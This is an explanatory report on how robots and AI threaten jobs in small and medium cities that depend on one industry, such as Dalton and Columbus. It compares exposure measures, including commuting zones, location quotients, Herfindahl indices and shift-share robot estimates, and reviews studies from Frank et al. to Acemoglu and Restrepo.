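# Automation and retraining in small and medium cities that depend on one or a few industries

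## Towns that depend on one industry, and what an automation shock is

Some small and medium cities get a large share of their jobs from one or a few industries. Dalton, Georgia, depends on carpet mills, Columbus, Indiana, on engine and vehicle plants, and Rochester, Minnesota, on health care. Specialisation has made many towns prosperous, because firms in the same industry benefit from sharing suppliers and skilled workers. It also means that changes in the industry can affect the whole town. Automation, the use of machines or software for work that people used to do, is one such change. Industrial robots mainly affected factory towns, but artificial intelligence (AI) is now automating work in offices and clinics as well.

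Randall Patton, a historian of the carpet trade, estimated that mills within 65 miles of Dalton make about 85% of the carpet sold in the United States. The Dalton metropolitan area had 66,300 jobs in April 2026, according to the *All Employees* payroll series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Textile product mills, the category that includes carpet, had 11,200 of those jobs, or 17%. Columbus depends even more on factories, which had about 18,000 of its 50,900 jobs, or 35%, in September 2026, also according to FRED.

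### The area in which people live and work

These figures describe metropolitan areas, not municipalities. Municipal boundaries are poorly suited to counting jobs because workers cross them every day. If a mill in a town closes, some households outside the town lose wages, and residents who worked at the mill can look for jobs well beyond the town line. Economists therefore study the local labour market, the area within which most people both live and work. *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, makes the same case against using county lines, which are largely political.

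Columbus had about 50,000 jobs in mid-2026 but only 38,196 employed residents in April, according to FRED's *Employed Persons in Columbus, IN (MSA)*. The two numbers come from different surveys, and the first counts a person with two jobs twice, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that thousands of people drive in from outside the metropolitan area.

US statisticians define a metropolitan area as an urban core of at least 50,000 people plus the neighbouring counties with heavy commuting to or from it. A micropolitan area has a smaller core of at least 10,000. The most rural counties fall outside both. The National Center for Health Statistics puts 1,300 of the 3,144 US counties in this group, with 5.4% of the population.

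Commuting zones cover the whole country, and for that reason much American research on local job losses uses them. The USDA Economic Research Service builds them from the commuter flows between each pair of counties:

$$\text{flow}_{AB} = \frac{C_{AB} + C_{BA}}{\min(W_A,\, W_B)}$$

$C_{AB}$ is the number of people who live in county A and work in county B, $C_{BA}$ is the number who commute the other way, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the numbers of workers who live in each county. If 3,000 people commute from a county of 20,000 workers to one of 100,000, and 1,000 commute the other way, the flow is (3,000 + 1,000) / 20,000, or 0.2. Dividing by the smaller workforce attaches small counties to their larger neighbours. The procedure joins the two counties with the strongest flow and treats them as one unit, then joins the next strongest pair. It stops when no two units have an average flow above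 0.023. The preliminary 2020 version sorts 3,222 counties into 592 zones.

Because the method is mechanical, the preliminary map puts San Diego in the same zone as three counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours away by car. Researchers chose the 2.3% figure because it best reproduced the 1990 map, and it isn't based on any theory of how far a labour market reaches.

The European Union and the OECD use the functional urban area. ESPON (2024), an EU regional research programme, defines this as a city with a dense centre of at least 50,000 people, plus the surrounding districts where at least 15% of employed residents commute to the city. On any of these definitions, a small town a short drive from a metropolis usually belongs to the metropolis's labour market, so its residents have the same choice of employers, while a town of the same size with no city within reach is its own labour market.

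### What counts as small or medium

There is no common size threshold for small and medium cities. The OECD published its size classes in *Functional urban areas* (2019), and China's State Council published its own in *China to apply new city classification standards* (2014). The American classes come from the National Center for Health Statistics.

| Source | Small | Medium | Population counted |
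|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 50,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 250,000 | City and its commuting area |
| National Center for Health Statistics | 50,000 to 249,999 | 250,000 to 999,999 | All counties of the metropolitan area |
| China's State Council | Under 500,000 | 500,000 to 1 million | Permanent residents of the urban area |

A place of 400,000 people is thus a small city in China, a medium one in the United States and, for the OECD, a metropolitan area, above both the small and medium classes. As the last column shows, the classes count different populations. The Chinese classes count the permanent residents of the urban area, according to teaching material from the Hong Kong Education Bureau. The US and OECD classes also include the districts where commuters live, so the same number can describe quite different places.

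The OECD's more recent *Unlocking the Potential of Intermediary Cities for Regional Development* merges its two lower size classes into one group of 50,000 to 250,000 people and leaves out capitals and each country's largest urban areas. The group contains 555 cities and 9% of the OECD's urban population. In the EU the share is 19%, and more than half of the EU cities in the group lost population between 2014 and 2024. Many of these cities would therefore already be shrinking when an automation shock hit.

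### Measuring dependence on an industry

Two formulas do most of the work. The location quotient compares an industry's share of local jobs with its share of national jobs:

$$LQ = \frac{e_i / e}{E_i / E}$$

Here $e_i$ is local employment in industry $i$, $e$ is total local employment, and $E_i$ and $E$ are the national equivalents. A value of 1 means the industry has the same share of jobs locally as nationally. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *QCEW Location Quotient Details* gives the example of New York County (Manhattan), where private financial firms provided 16.8% of jobs in March 2026, compared with 5.6% nationally, a quotient of 2.99.

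Dalton's textile product mills supplied 17% of local jobs in the same month, almost exactly finance's share in Manhattan. The whole country had only 94,200 such jobs, according to FRED's *All Employees, Textile Product Mills*, or 0.06% of employment, so Dalton's quotient is near 280. The two places depend equally on their leading industry, but the quotient also reflects how rare that industry is elsewhere, and hence how far a worker might have to go to find the same trade. *Existing Industry Support*, from the local development agency Greater Columbus EDC, reports quotients of 23 for engines and machinery and 7.2 for vehicles and other transport equipment in Columbus. Both are far below Dalton's, although manufacturing as a whole employs twice as large a share of workers in Columbus as textile product mills do in Dalton.

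The Herfindahl index measures industrial concentration, the degree to which a place's jobs are gathered in few industries. It is the sum of the squared industry shares:

$$H = \sum_i \left(\frac{e_i}{e}\right)^2$$

The index is 1 if one industry has every job, and it approaches 0 if there are many industries of equal size. Squaring the shares gives large industries most of the weight. An industry with a quarter of all jobs adds 0.0625 to the index, while one with 3% adds 0.0009. Some publications multiply the result by 10,000. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) does this, so its figure of 1,741 for Delaware corresponds to 0.17. Its figures use shares of wages for work that AI could do, rather than shares of jobs.

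*Fires and Local Labor Markets* (2023), a study of how wildfires affect employment, reports concentration values for US counties from 0.110 in Storey County, Nevada, to 0.886 in Petroleum County, Montana, where a single sector must hold around nine jobs in ten. More concentrated counties tend to have fewer people, but the correlation is only −0.07. Small places do not usually depend on one industry, so size and concentration need to be treated separately.

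The index also gives the same value to a town with a quarter of its jobs in a hospital and to one with a quarter in a car plant, though different technologies threaten those jobs. Its value depends on how finely the statistician divides the economy. The wildfire study used broad sectors, which group carpet and engine production together as manufacturing.

A simple cut-off is often enough to identify dependence on an industry. The USDA Economic Research Service's *High manufacturing-concentration counties, 2025 edition* (2025) sets it at 25% of earnings or 17% of jobs from manufacturing. Dalton reaches that level with carpets and related products alone. Dependence on manufacturing is common outside metropolitan areas. The USDA Economic Research Service found that manufacturing was dominant in 495 of 1,958 rural counties, while 777 had no dominant industry among those it examined.

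### From a task to a lost job

Automation first affects individual tasks within a job. A machine that takes over one task, such as inspecting carpet for flaws, may leave the job in place with different duties. Jobs are lost if the employer then needs fewer people. They can also be lost when a plant elsewhere automates and undercuts the local one, forcing it to close. The closure then looks like the result of ordinary competition.

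A displaced worker is someone who loses a job through no fault of their own, because the employer closes, shrinks or replaces the work. An employer that automates and leaves posts empty as people retire displaces nobody, but the town still has fewer jobs, and the young people who would have filled them lose out. Official figures capture little of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) covers people who had held a job for at least three years and lost or left it because the plant closed or moved, work ran short or the employer abolished the position, any of which could result from automation.

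Forward-looking studies measure exposure, which is how much of a place's work a technology could do or change, not how many jobs it will eliminate. *AI and the economic divide* (2025) estimated AI's potential impact on American metropolitan areas. Heller reports in *Yes, AI will reshape American cities, but not equally* that Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs, whose team made those estimates, expects jobs to change rather than disappear. A city is vulnerable if it is exposed and would also struggle to absorb any job losses. *The Dynamic Resilience of Urban Labour Networks* (2022) found that which cities look most exposed depends heavily on how exposure is measured.

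### How automation differs from a closure or a recession

Automation usually has no clear date or list of affected workers, unlike a plant closure, where officials know the date and the employer and can count the people affected. In *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues followed workers at Dutch firms that made large investments in automation. Those workers became more likely to leave their employer and worked fewer days, while their wage rates hardly changed. Over five years they lost about 8% of one year's earnings, or 9% in the published version, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*. The effects were more gradual than those found in earlier research on mass layoffs, and far fewer workers lost their jobs.

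The 9% is an average over everyone on the payroll before the investment, so the people who lost work must have lost much more. The evidence also predates generative AI (software that produces text, code and images), which a firm can adopt without waiting for a new production line. Change has been gradual so far, but it may not be with every technology.

*Challenger Report August 2026* (2026), by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, counts 116,175 announced US job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and August 2026. AI was the most cited reason, accounting for about 22% of all announced cuts, but these cuts equal less than 0.1% of the country's 154.8 million jobs. The tally misses posts that employers quietly leave unfilled, and it may include cuts for which AI is a convenient explanation.

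A recession is quick and visible, and it hits many employers at once. When the American housing market collapsed, Dalton's carpet companies began mass layoffs, some closed for good and the unemployment rate doubled, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What recovery?*. Between April 2011 and April 2012 alone, the area lost 4,300 jobs, or 6.4% of its workforce, by the figures available in 2012. But demand for carpet can recover, and some of the jobs can return. After automation, a firm that can make the same carpet with fewer people has no reason to return to its old headcount unless orders grow well past their old level. The two shocks can also overlap, since a firm that cut staff in a recession may buy machines instead of rehiring.

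### The same automation in a town and in a large city

Suppose a town has 40,000 jobs, 10,000 of them in one industry. With roughly one job for every two residents, it would have about 80,000 people, making it a small city by all three definitions above. Suppose also that a large city has 2,000,000 jobs, 60,000 of them in the same industry, and that automation removes 30% of the industry's jobs in both places.

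| | Town | Large city |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 40,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Jobs in the industry | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Industry's share of jobs | 25% | 3% |
| Jobs lost | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Loss as a share of all jobs | 7.5% | 0.9% |

The last line is the industry's share of employment multiplied by the rate of loss, which is 0.25 × 0.30 for the town and 0.03 × 0.30 for the city. The city loses six times as many jobs as the town, but the town loses more than eight times as large a share of its employment. That share does not depend on the size of the place. A town with 3% of its jobs in the industry would also lose 0.9% of its employment, and a metropolis with 25% would lose 7.5%. If small cities generally suffer more, it must be because they are more concentrated, because their industries are easier to automate, or because each lost job does more harm there.

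The speed of the loss matters as much as its size. A loss of 7.5% within a year would be worse than Dalton's in 2011–12. Spread over ten years, it comes to 300 jobs a year, or 3% of the industry's original workforce. That is not far above the rate at which people with forty-year careers retire, so most of the shrinkage could happen through retirement, without mass layoffs. The 3,000 jobs don't include any losses among the suppliers and shops that depend on the industry.

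## Which towns are exposed to robots and to AI

Whether small towns are more exposed to automation than large cities depends on the technology. The best-known estimate from before generative AI put small American cities at greater risk than large ones. Most estimates for generative AI rank large centres of knowledge work and some small university towns as the most exposed. Nearly all of these estimates use the same method, so its limits affect how their results should be interpreted.

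### How researchers score a place

Researchers rarely examine what employers in a particular town could automate. They rate each occupation or industry once, for the whole country, and then average the ratings using the town's mix of jobs:

$$E_m = \sum_j \text{share}_m(j) \times s(j)$$

Here $\text{share}_m(j)$ is the fraction of jobs in place $m$ that belong to occupation $j$, and $s(j)$ is the rating of that occupation, usually between 0 and 1. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, a 2026 study from Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, uses Abilene, Texas, as an example in its methodology. Abilene has 50 chief executives, an occupation with an AI exposure rating of 0.63, so they contribute 50 × 0.63, or 31.5. All occupations together contribute 31,890.5. Dividing this total by the 63,940 workers covered gives Abilene a score of 0.50.

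The method assumes that a given job is equally exposed everywhere. A machine operator in a mill that bought new equipment last year gets the same rating as one in a mill that hasn't invested for decades. Two towns' scores can differ only because of their mix of jobs, and since every town has teachers, cashiers, nurses and drivers, the scores tend to be similar.

Dependence on one industry moves a town's score away from the average, up or down depending on the industry. In the earlier example,
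one industry provided 25% of the jobs in a town and 3% in a large city. If all other jobs average 0.50 in both places and the industry's jobs score 0.80, the town scores 0.575 and the city 0.509. If the industry's jobs score 0.20, the town scores 0.425 and the city 0.491. Concentrated towns should therefore appear at both ends of a ranking, and a new technology can move a town from one end to the other.

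### Small cities and the automation of the 2010s

*Small cities face greater impact from automation* (Frank, Sun and colleagues, 2018) applied this formula to 380 American urban areas, using 2014 employment in about 700 occupations. It took its ratings from Frey and Osborne, two Oxford researchers who had estimated the probability that computers could take over each occupation. The score is the share of local jobs that automation could be expected to replace or change, and it was between half and three-quarters in every city.

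Scores fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold rise in city size, such as from 100,000 jobs to a million. The correlation between size and score was −0.53, so size alone accounted for 28% of the variation between cities. As a group, the 50 smallest cities scored 0.65 and the 50 largest 0.60. Automation could thus affect 65 of every 100 jobs in the small cities and 60 in the large ones, a modest gap.

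The result also depends on which risk ratings are used. Frey and Osborne rated 47% of American jobs as high risk, while a more cautious study for the OECD put the share at 9%. When Frank and colleagues used the more cautious ratings, small cities still scored higher, but the slope shrank to −1.24 points and the correlation to −0.26, so city size explained only about 7% of the variation.

In an occupation-by-occupation comparison of small and large cities, cashiers contributed most to the gap, because they are more common in small cities and their work was rated easy to automate. Software developers also widened the gap, because they are relatively more common in large cities and their work was rated hard to automate. Elementary school teachers narrowed it, because their work was also rated hard to automate but they make up a larger share of jobs in small cities.

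Technical jobs are especially scarce in small cities. Frank and colleagues modeled the number of workers in a group of occupations as proportional to city size raised to a power $\beta$. For the group that includes mathematicians and chemists, $\beta$ was 1.39, so a city ten times as large has about 25 times as many of these workers. For managers, $\beta$ was 1.08 (about 12 times as many), and for entertainment and service workers it was 0.94 (about 9 times as many).

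The advantage of large cities depended heavily on the belief that technical work was safe from automation. Frank and colleagues calculated that the ratings would have to be wrong by more than 50% for the link with city size to disappear. But errors weaken such a result far more when they all run in the same direction, as these did. Researchers who rate occupations by their exposure to generative AI now put software and analytical work among the most exposed.

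### Why large cities count as more specialised

Frank and colleagues also found that large cities are more specialised than small ones, which seems to contradict the whole idea of the one-industry town. They were measuring occupations, though, not industries. Their measure, normalised Shannon entropy, describes how evenly workers are spread over the occupations in a city:

$$H_m = -\frac{\sum_j p_m(j)\,\log p_m(j)}{\log N_m}$$

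Here $p_m(j)$ is the share of the city's workers in occupation $j$, and $N_m$ is the number of occupations in the city. The value is 1 if every occupation has the same number of workers and approaches 0 as workers concentrate in a few occupations.

A hypothetical town with four occupations (machine operators, mechanics, clerks and drivers), each employing a quarter of the workers, has an entropy of 1. A city with eight occupations, two employing 30% of workers each and the other six sharing the remaining 40% equally, has an entropy of 0.87. The city has more occupations but counts as more specialised because its workers are less evenly spread. Real large cities also have more occupations and a less even spread of workers than small ones, which Frank and colleagues attribute to the division of labour. Large firms can keep specialists busy, and specialists move to where those firms are.

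Now suppose that everyone in the imaginary town works for the same carpet mill. The town's mix of occupations is as diverse as it can be, but its Herfindahl index by industry is 1, the highest possible value. If the mill closes, workers in all four occupations lose their jobs. The city's software developers, by contrast, may work for banks, hospitals and retailers, so a slump in one of these industries leaves most of them employed. They are more vulnerable to a technology that can write software, because it affects them in every industry at once.

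It isn't clear that size itself protects a city. A statistical model with city size, income, education, output per person and the number of occupations explained 53% of the variation in scores, and adding the measures of specialisation raised this to 66%. But size and specialisation are so closely related that the estimated effect of size changed sign between versions of the model. Among small cities, Boulder, Colorado, was notably less exposed than the model predicted, and Carson City, Nevada, was notably more exposed.

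### How generative AI changes the ranking

The OECD has measured exposure to older automation and to generative AI across the same regions, so the two can be compared. *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2024* (OECD, 2024) uses a survey in which experts judged how well the technology of late 2021 could perform various skills and abilities. It counts an occupation as being at high risk if more than a quarter of its skills and abilities were highly automatable. About 12% of workers were in such occupations, and the share ranged from under 1% in Greater London to almost 29% in La Guajira, Colombia. The capital region had the lowest share in 22 of the 28 countries with figures for several regions. Manufacturing was the main reason for these differences. In Europe, a third of manufacturing jobs were at high risk, five times the share in mining, the industry with the next-highest share.

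The OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024), a chapter of the same report, counts workers as exposed to generative AI if a language model could halve the time needed for at least 20% of their occupation's tasks without lowering quality. By this definition, 32% of workers in urban areas were exposed, compared with 21% elsewhere. A stricter measure raises the threshold to half of the tasks and assumes that companies will build suitable software around the models. By that measure, the share ranges from 16% in Guerrero, Mexico, to 77% in Greater London, the region with the fewest jobs at risk from older automation. La Guajira, where that risk was greatest, is the least exposed region in Colombia, with under a third of Bogotá's share.

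The task ratings date from 2023 and are based on models such as ChatGPT 3.5, so the figures of 32% and 21% understate what current models can do. The stricter measure is probably the better guide now. Most of the regions are as large as states or provinces, so a rural region with low exposure can contain a university town with high exposure. Only figures for individual labour markets would show this.

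Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, scored 386 US metropolitan areas on their exposure to generative AI, using jobs advertised in the twelve months to May 2026. Its researchers rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how much generative AI could change the way people perform them. They then calculated the share of skills in each sector that AI could largely transform and weighted the sectors by their share of local job postings. The average score was 44. San Jose scored highest with 59, followed by Seattle with 57 and Washington with 54. The lowest scores, about 40 or 41, were in Homosassa Springs in Florida, Gettysburg and Williamsport in Pennsylvania, Gadsden in Alabama and Kankakee in Illinois, where many of the advertised jobs are in factories, health care and shops.

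The least exposed places are only about four points below the average, whereas San Jose is 15 points above it. The score separates a few technology centres from everywhere else, but it is little use for comparing ordinary small cities. Lexington Park, Maryland, is an exception, a small labour market with high exposure to generative AI. Its score of about 50 is level with that of Los Angeles. The dominant employer is a naval air station that tests new military technology, so many of the area's advertised jobs are technical and scientific.

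Job postings are an imperfect measure of the jobs a town has. A hospital that constantly has to replace staff affects its town's score much more than a mill that isn't hiring and whose workers stay for decades. For a town built around one old employer, the score may describe the rest of the local economy better than its main industry.

Digital Planet measures exposure and also projects job losses. Its middle estimate is that AI will displace 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs over the next two to five years. By industry, projected losses range from 18% of jobs in information to 0.6% in hotels and restaurants, with 4.3% in manufacturing and 3.6% in health care. The places with the largest projected losses relative to their employment include San Jose, Washington and Durham, North Carolina, but also Boulder, Ann Arbor, Bloomington and other small university towns. Boulder, which looked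 unusually safe in 2018, is now among the 25 cities at highest risk. Kokomo, Indiana, and Enid, Oklahoma, are near the bottom of the ranking.

The percentages are high in university towns because researchers, programmers, writers and analysts make up so much of local employment. Digital Planet attributes them partly to smaller workforces, but that can't be right, because a small workforce reduces the number of jobs lost as well as the total.

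Even a factory town with a low projection could lose manufacturing jobs to AI. Within manufacturing, Digital Planet projects a 4.3% loss of jobs and a 6.0% loss of income. The income loss is larger because the jobs at risk, mostly in management and administration rather than on the production line, pay more than average. A town like Kokomo would lose some of its better-paid office jobs.

The size of these projections depends on assumptions that nobody has yet been able to test. Digital Planet assumes that language models already perform a quarter of the most automatable tasks, and that every task will move the same distance up the same S-shaped curve. At the distance it chose, a task that is 1% automated today becomes 60% automated, and one that is 10% automated reaches 94%. The method has no way to convert this distance into years, so the horizon of two to five years is a judgement. The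 projections also leave out new jobs, and the estimates of total losses range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The ranking of the towns is probably more reliable than the percentages, since it mainly reflects which jobs each town has.

### Patents and the one-industry town

Measuring exposure with patents produces a different map of the affected places. In *AI and the economic divide*, Quercia's team at Nokia Bell Labs measured how closely AI inventions match the tasks people do at work. The paper uses the same data as *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), which started with 74,875 American patents granted between 2015 and 2022 and kept the 24,758 that cover core applications of AI. A language-processing model compared these patents with descriptions of 17,879 tasks in 759 occupations. Quercia's team then calculated AI's potential impact on each metropolitan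 area.

The most affected areas included hubs of creative industries and places that lack economic diversity. *AI Is Reshaping American Cities*, Quercia's summary of the study, gives Dalton, Columbus and Rochester as examples. The San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle also score high. The least affected areas include Daphne-Fairhope-Foley in Alabama, Coeur d'Alene in Idaho and Grants Pass in Oregon, where jobs are spread over a wider range of industries.

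Columbus and Kokomo are both Indiana factory towns, yet Columbus is near the top of the patent ranking and Kokomo is near the bottom of Digital Planet's. The most likely reason is that the two studies cover different kinds of AI. Inventors filed most of the patents before generative AI became widespread, when much AI work involved recognising images, predicting faults and controlling machines, which are useful in factories and hospitals. Language models mainly affect writing, coding and office work. A town like Columbus may be exposed to the earlier kind of AI on the production line and to language models in its offices, at different times.

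This study comes closest to linking exposure with dependence on one industry. Its specialised towns must tend to depend on industries whose tasks many AI patents cover, because the diverse towns that Quercia names are at the bottom of the ranking. Concentration alone would only pull scores away from the average, which would put specialised towns at both ends and diverse towns in the middle. Quercia does describe the specialised towns' industries as heavy in routine work. He also says that diverse cities are better able to absorb a shock, which may well be true, but a comparison of patents with tasks can't show it. A patent also doesn't show that any employer will find the invention worth buying.

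### Exposed workers who would struggle to find another job

A programmer with savings and a clerk without any may be equally exposed to AI, but losing a job would hurt the clerk much more. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) therefore combines AI exposure with a measure of adaptive capacity, or workers' ability to get through a job loss. The measure covers 356 occupations, which account for 95.9% of the American workforce.

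The index has four parts, including savings and age. It measures savings as the wealth of the median worker in the occupation, excluding homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracting unsecured debts. People with savings can search for longer before they have to accept an offer. Older workers find it harder to get a new job, so a larger share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score.

The third part measures how well a worker's skills would transfer to other jobs:

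$$T_i = \frac{\sum_j e_j\,(1+g_j)\,\text{sim}_{ij}}{\sum_j e_j\,(1+g_j)}$$

Here $e_j$ is national employment in occupation $j$, $g_j$ is its projected growth between 2024 and 2034, and $\text{sim}_{ij}$ is the similarity between the skills that occupations $i$ and $j$ require. The result is an average similarity that gives the most weight to large and growing occupations. Workers score well if many of the jobs likely to exist in ten years need skills like theirs.

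The last part is the density of the labour markets where people in the occupation work:

$$D_x = \sum_i \frac{e_{ix}}{e_x}\,\log\!\left(\frac{e_i}{a_i}\right)$$

Here $e_{ix}$ is the number of workers in occupation $x$ in area $i$, $e_i$ is the number of all workers in the area, $a_i$ is its land area, and $e_x$ is the occupation's total employment. A high value means that the occupation's workers tend to live near many jobs. Manning and Aguirre put the four parts on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and ranked the occupations. Workers in an occupation that scores 0.75 have more adaptive capacity than 75% of workers.

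Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Marketing managers and general secretaries have almost the same exposure, 60% and 59%, but the managers are at the very top of the capacity ranking and the secretaries are at 0.14. In San Jose and Seattle, much of the exposed work is done by people who could probably cope with losing it.

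Another 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of those covered, are in occupations that fall in both the quarter most exposed to AI and the quarter with the least capacity to adapt. About five million of them are office clerks, general secretaries or medical secretaries. Women make up 86% of the 6.1 million, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version for the Brookings Institution.

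The share of such workers ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% across 927 metropolitan and micropolitan areas. It is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, in small state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, and in small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Universities and state governments employ many administrative staff and account for a large part of all jobs in a small town. Carson City, which Frank and colleagues had already found more exposed than expected, also has one of the highest shares. San Jose's share is only 2.9%.

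The differences between most places are small, however. In nine areas in ten, between 3.1% and 5.2% of workers are vulnerable. In a town with 40,000 jobs, that is 1,240 to 2,080 workers. The 840 extra workers would matter to a local employment office, but they hold about 2% of the town's jobs.

A more serious limitation is that Manning and Aguirre calculated adaptive capacity by occupation, not by place. Every office clerk has the same score, whether in Laramie or in Manhattan. This affects the density part most, because it describes the average labour market in which clerks work, so the score for a clerk in Laramie partly reflects the many employers in large cities. The map therefore shows where clerical and administrative jobs make up a large share of employment, not where a clerk who loses one would have the most trouble finding another. It may also understate the difference between small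 towns and large cities.

The index also rests on research into fairly isolated job losses, where related occupations remained stable. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that if AI affects a whole group of similar occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' characteristics. A secretary with the skills for payroll work gains little from them if payroll offices are cutting staff too. This problem could be severe in a state capital or college town, where one large institution may introduce the same software in all its departments.

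### Which small towns are exposed

The studies mark quite different small places as exposed.

| Study | What it measures | Small places that score high | Places that score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | Computerisation, as judged before generative AI | Most small cities, especially those with many cashiers and manual workers | Large cities with many technical and managerial jobs |
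| *AI and the economic divide* | Match between tasks and AI patents | Specialised towns such as Dalton and Columbus | Diverse towns such as Coeur d'Alene |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Skills in advertised jobs that generative AI could transform | Lexington Park | Gettysburg and Kankakee |
| Digital Planet | Projected job losses from AI | University towns such as Boulder and Ithaca | Factory towns such as Kokomo |
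| Manning and Aguirre | Share of workers with high AI exposure and low adaptive capacity | College towns and state capitals such as Laramie and Frankfort | Technology centres such as San Jose |

A mayor who looked up only one of these measures could draw the wrong conclusion. Kokomo's low score from Digital Planet doesn't rule out high exposure to robots, nor did Boulder's good result in 2018 rule out exposure to language models. To judge its exposure, a town needs to know what work its main employers do and which technology could do it.

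None of the scores establishes that small towns as a group suffer more. Only the oldest estimate shows a clear link with town size, and its gap is just five jobs in a hundred. Dependence on one industry can make a much larger difference, as in the earlier example of the town and the large city.

An average also doesn't show how the exposed jobs are divided among employers. Suppose that two towns have 40,000 jobs each and that AI could do the work in 4,000 of them. In one town, those jobs are spread across 400 employers, who will adopt the technology at different times or not at all, and many of whom can wait for people to retire. In the other, all 4,000 are at one plant, where a single investment decision could affect them all. The two towns have the same exposure, but only the second risks having 4,000 people look for work at once, with few other employers nearby.

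## What automation has done so far to jobs in exposed places

Exposure scores describe only what a technology could do to local jobs, so economists measure its actual effect by comparing employment in more and less exposed places over many years. The longest record is for industrial robots. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States between 1990 and 2007 and found that employment and wages did worse in zones whose industries adopted more robots.

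The study defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that can do several tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. A textile loom doesn't qualify because it has only one purpose. The study therefore misses much of the automation in a town like Dalton, whose mills rely on specialised machines.

### From robot counts to a local estimate

Acemoglu and Restrepo had no count of the robots in each commuting zone, so they estimated how many each zone was likely to have. They began with 19 industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, and calculated how many robots each industry added per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007:

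$$APR_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_j\left[\frac{M^j_{i,2007}-M^j_{i,1993}}{L^j_{i,1990}} - g^j_i\,\frac{M^j_{i,1993}}{L^j_{i,1990}}\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of robots in industry $i$ in country $j$, $L$ is the industry's employment in thousands, and $g$ is the growth of its output. The second term subtracts the robots an industry would have added by producing more in the same way. This adjustment makes little difference because there were few robots in 1993. Car-making, plastics and chemicals, and metal products each added more than 7.5 robots per thousand workers, while textiles, paper and furniture added few.

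The next step was to weight these figures by the industries' shares of local jobs:

$$\text{exposure}_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci} \times APR_i$$

Here $\ell_{ci}$ is industry $i$'s share of employment in zone $c$. Economists call this a shift-share measure. It estimates a local shock by weighting the wider change in each industry by that industry's share of local jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo used the shares from 1970, before robots could have affected them.

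Acemoglu and Restrepo used European robot adoption to predict American adoption in each zone, and related only the predicted part to changes in employment and wages. They did this because American adoption partly reflects American conditions. A recession in Detroit, for example, could lead carmakers both to cut jobs and to change their plans for buying robots, so a simple comparison of robots and jobs would confuse the effects of the recession with those of the robots. It would have little influence, however, on what car plants in France or Sweden buy. If an industry adopts robots on both sides of the Atlantic, better technology is the likely reason. This method wouldn't remove the effect of a shock that hit the same industry in Europe and America at once, such as new competition from Asia.

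To see how concentration affects the score, suppose car-making adds 20 robots per thousand workers, carpet-making adds none, and the rest of the economy adds one.

| Place | Calculation | Exposure (robots per thousand workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Town with 25% of jobs in car-making | 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 1 | 5.75 |
| Large city with 3% of jobs in car-making | 0.03 × 20 + 0.97 × 1 | 1.57 |
| Town with 25% of jobs in carpet-making | 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 | 0.75 |

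The two towns are equally concentrated, but one has nearly four times the city's exposure and the other has half. The real figures vary just as widely. Exposure rose by less than 0.7 robots per thousand workers in many parts of the country, but by five to ten in parts of Texas and the industrial Midwest. Seven of the ten most exposed zones were in Michigan, including Detroit and much smaller places such as Alpena, Saginaw and Mount Pleasant.

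### Were these places already in decline?

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the zones that later had high exposure to robots were not already falling behind between 1970 and 1990. They checked this because factory towns might have lost jobs after 1990 even without robots. For each additional robot per thousand workers in the European-based measure, the employment-to-population ratio (the share of working-age people who have a job) changed by 0.006 percentage points over that earlier period (standard error 0.07), which is indistinguishable from zero. After 1990 it changed by −0.45 points (standard error 0.06).

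The industries that added the most robots raised their value added (the value of what they produce minus the cost of materials) by 2% to 4% a year, so weak demand for their products is an unlikely explanation for the job losses. Exposed zones also had more of the specialist companies that install and program robots, which suggests that the score reflects where the robots went.

### The local effect and the national effect

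In Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimate, one more robot per thousand workers lowers a zone's employment ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. American industry added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so these figures also describe the total effect on an average zone over that period. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people, and a drop of 0.39 percentage points is 3.9 fewer people with jobs per thousand, so roughly six jobs are lost per robot.

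These figures measure a gap between places. Employment could have grown in an exposed zone and still have fallen behind growth elsewhere.

The estimated national effect is smaller. One more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment ratio by an estimated 0.2 points and wages by 0.42%, a loss of about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. The effect is smaller because a robot in Michigan can make cars cheaper for buyers in Oregon and raise profits for shareholders in New York. Comparing zones can't detect a benefit that all of them share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated it with a model of trade between zones. The model assumes, among other things, that robots cut costs by about 30% and that each does the work of three people, so the national figures are less certain than the local ones. An early version of the study, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017), put the fall in the employment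 ratio at 0.18 to 0.34 points.

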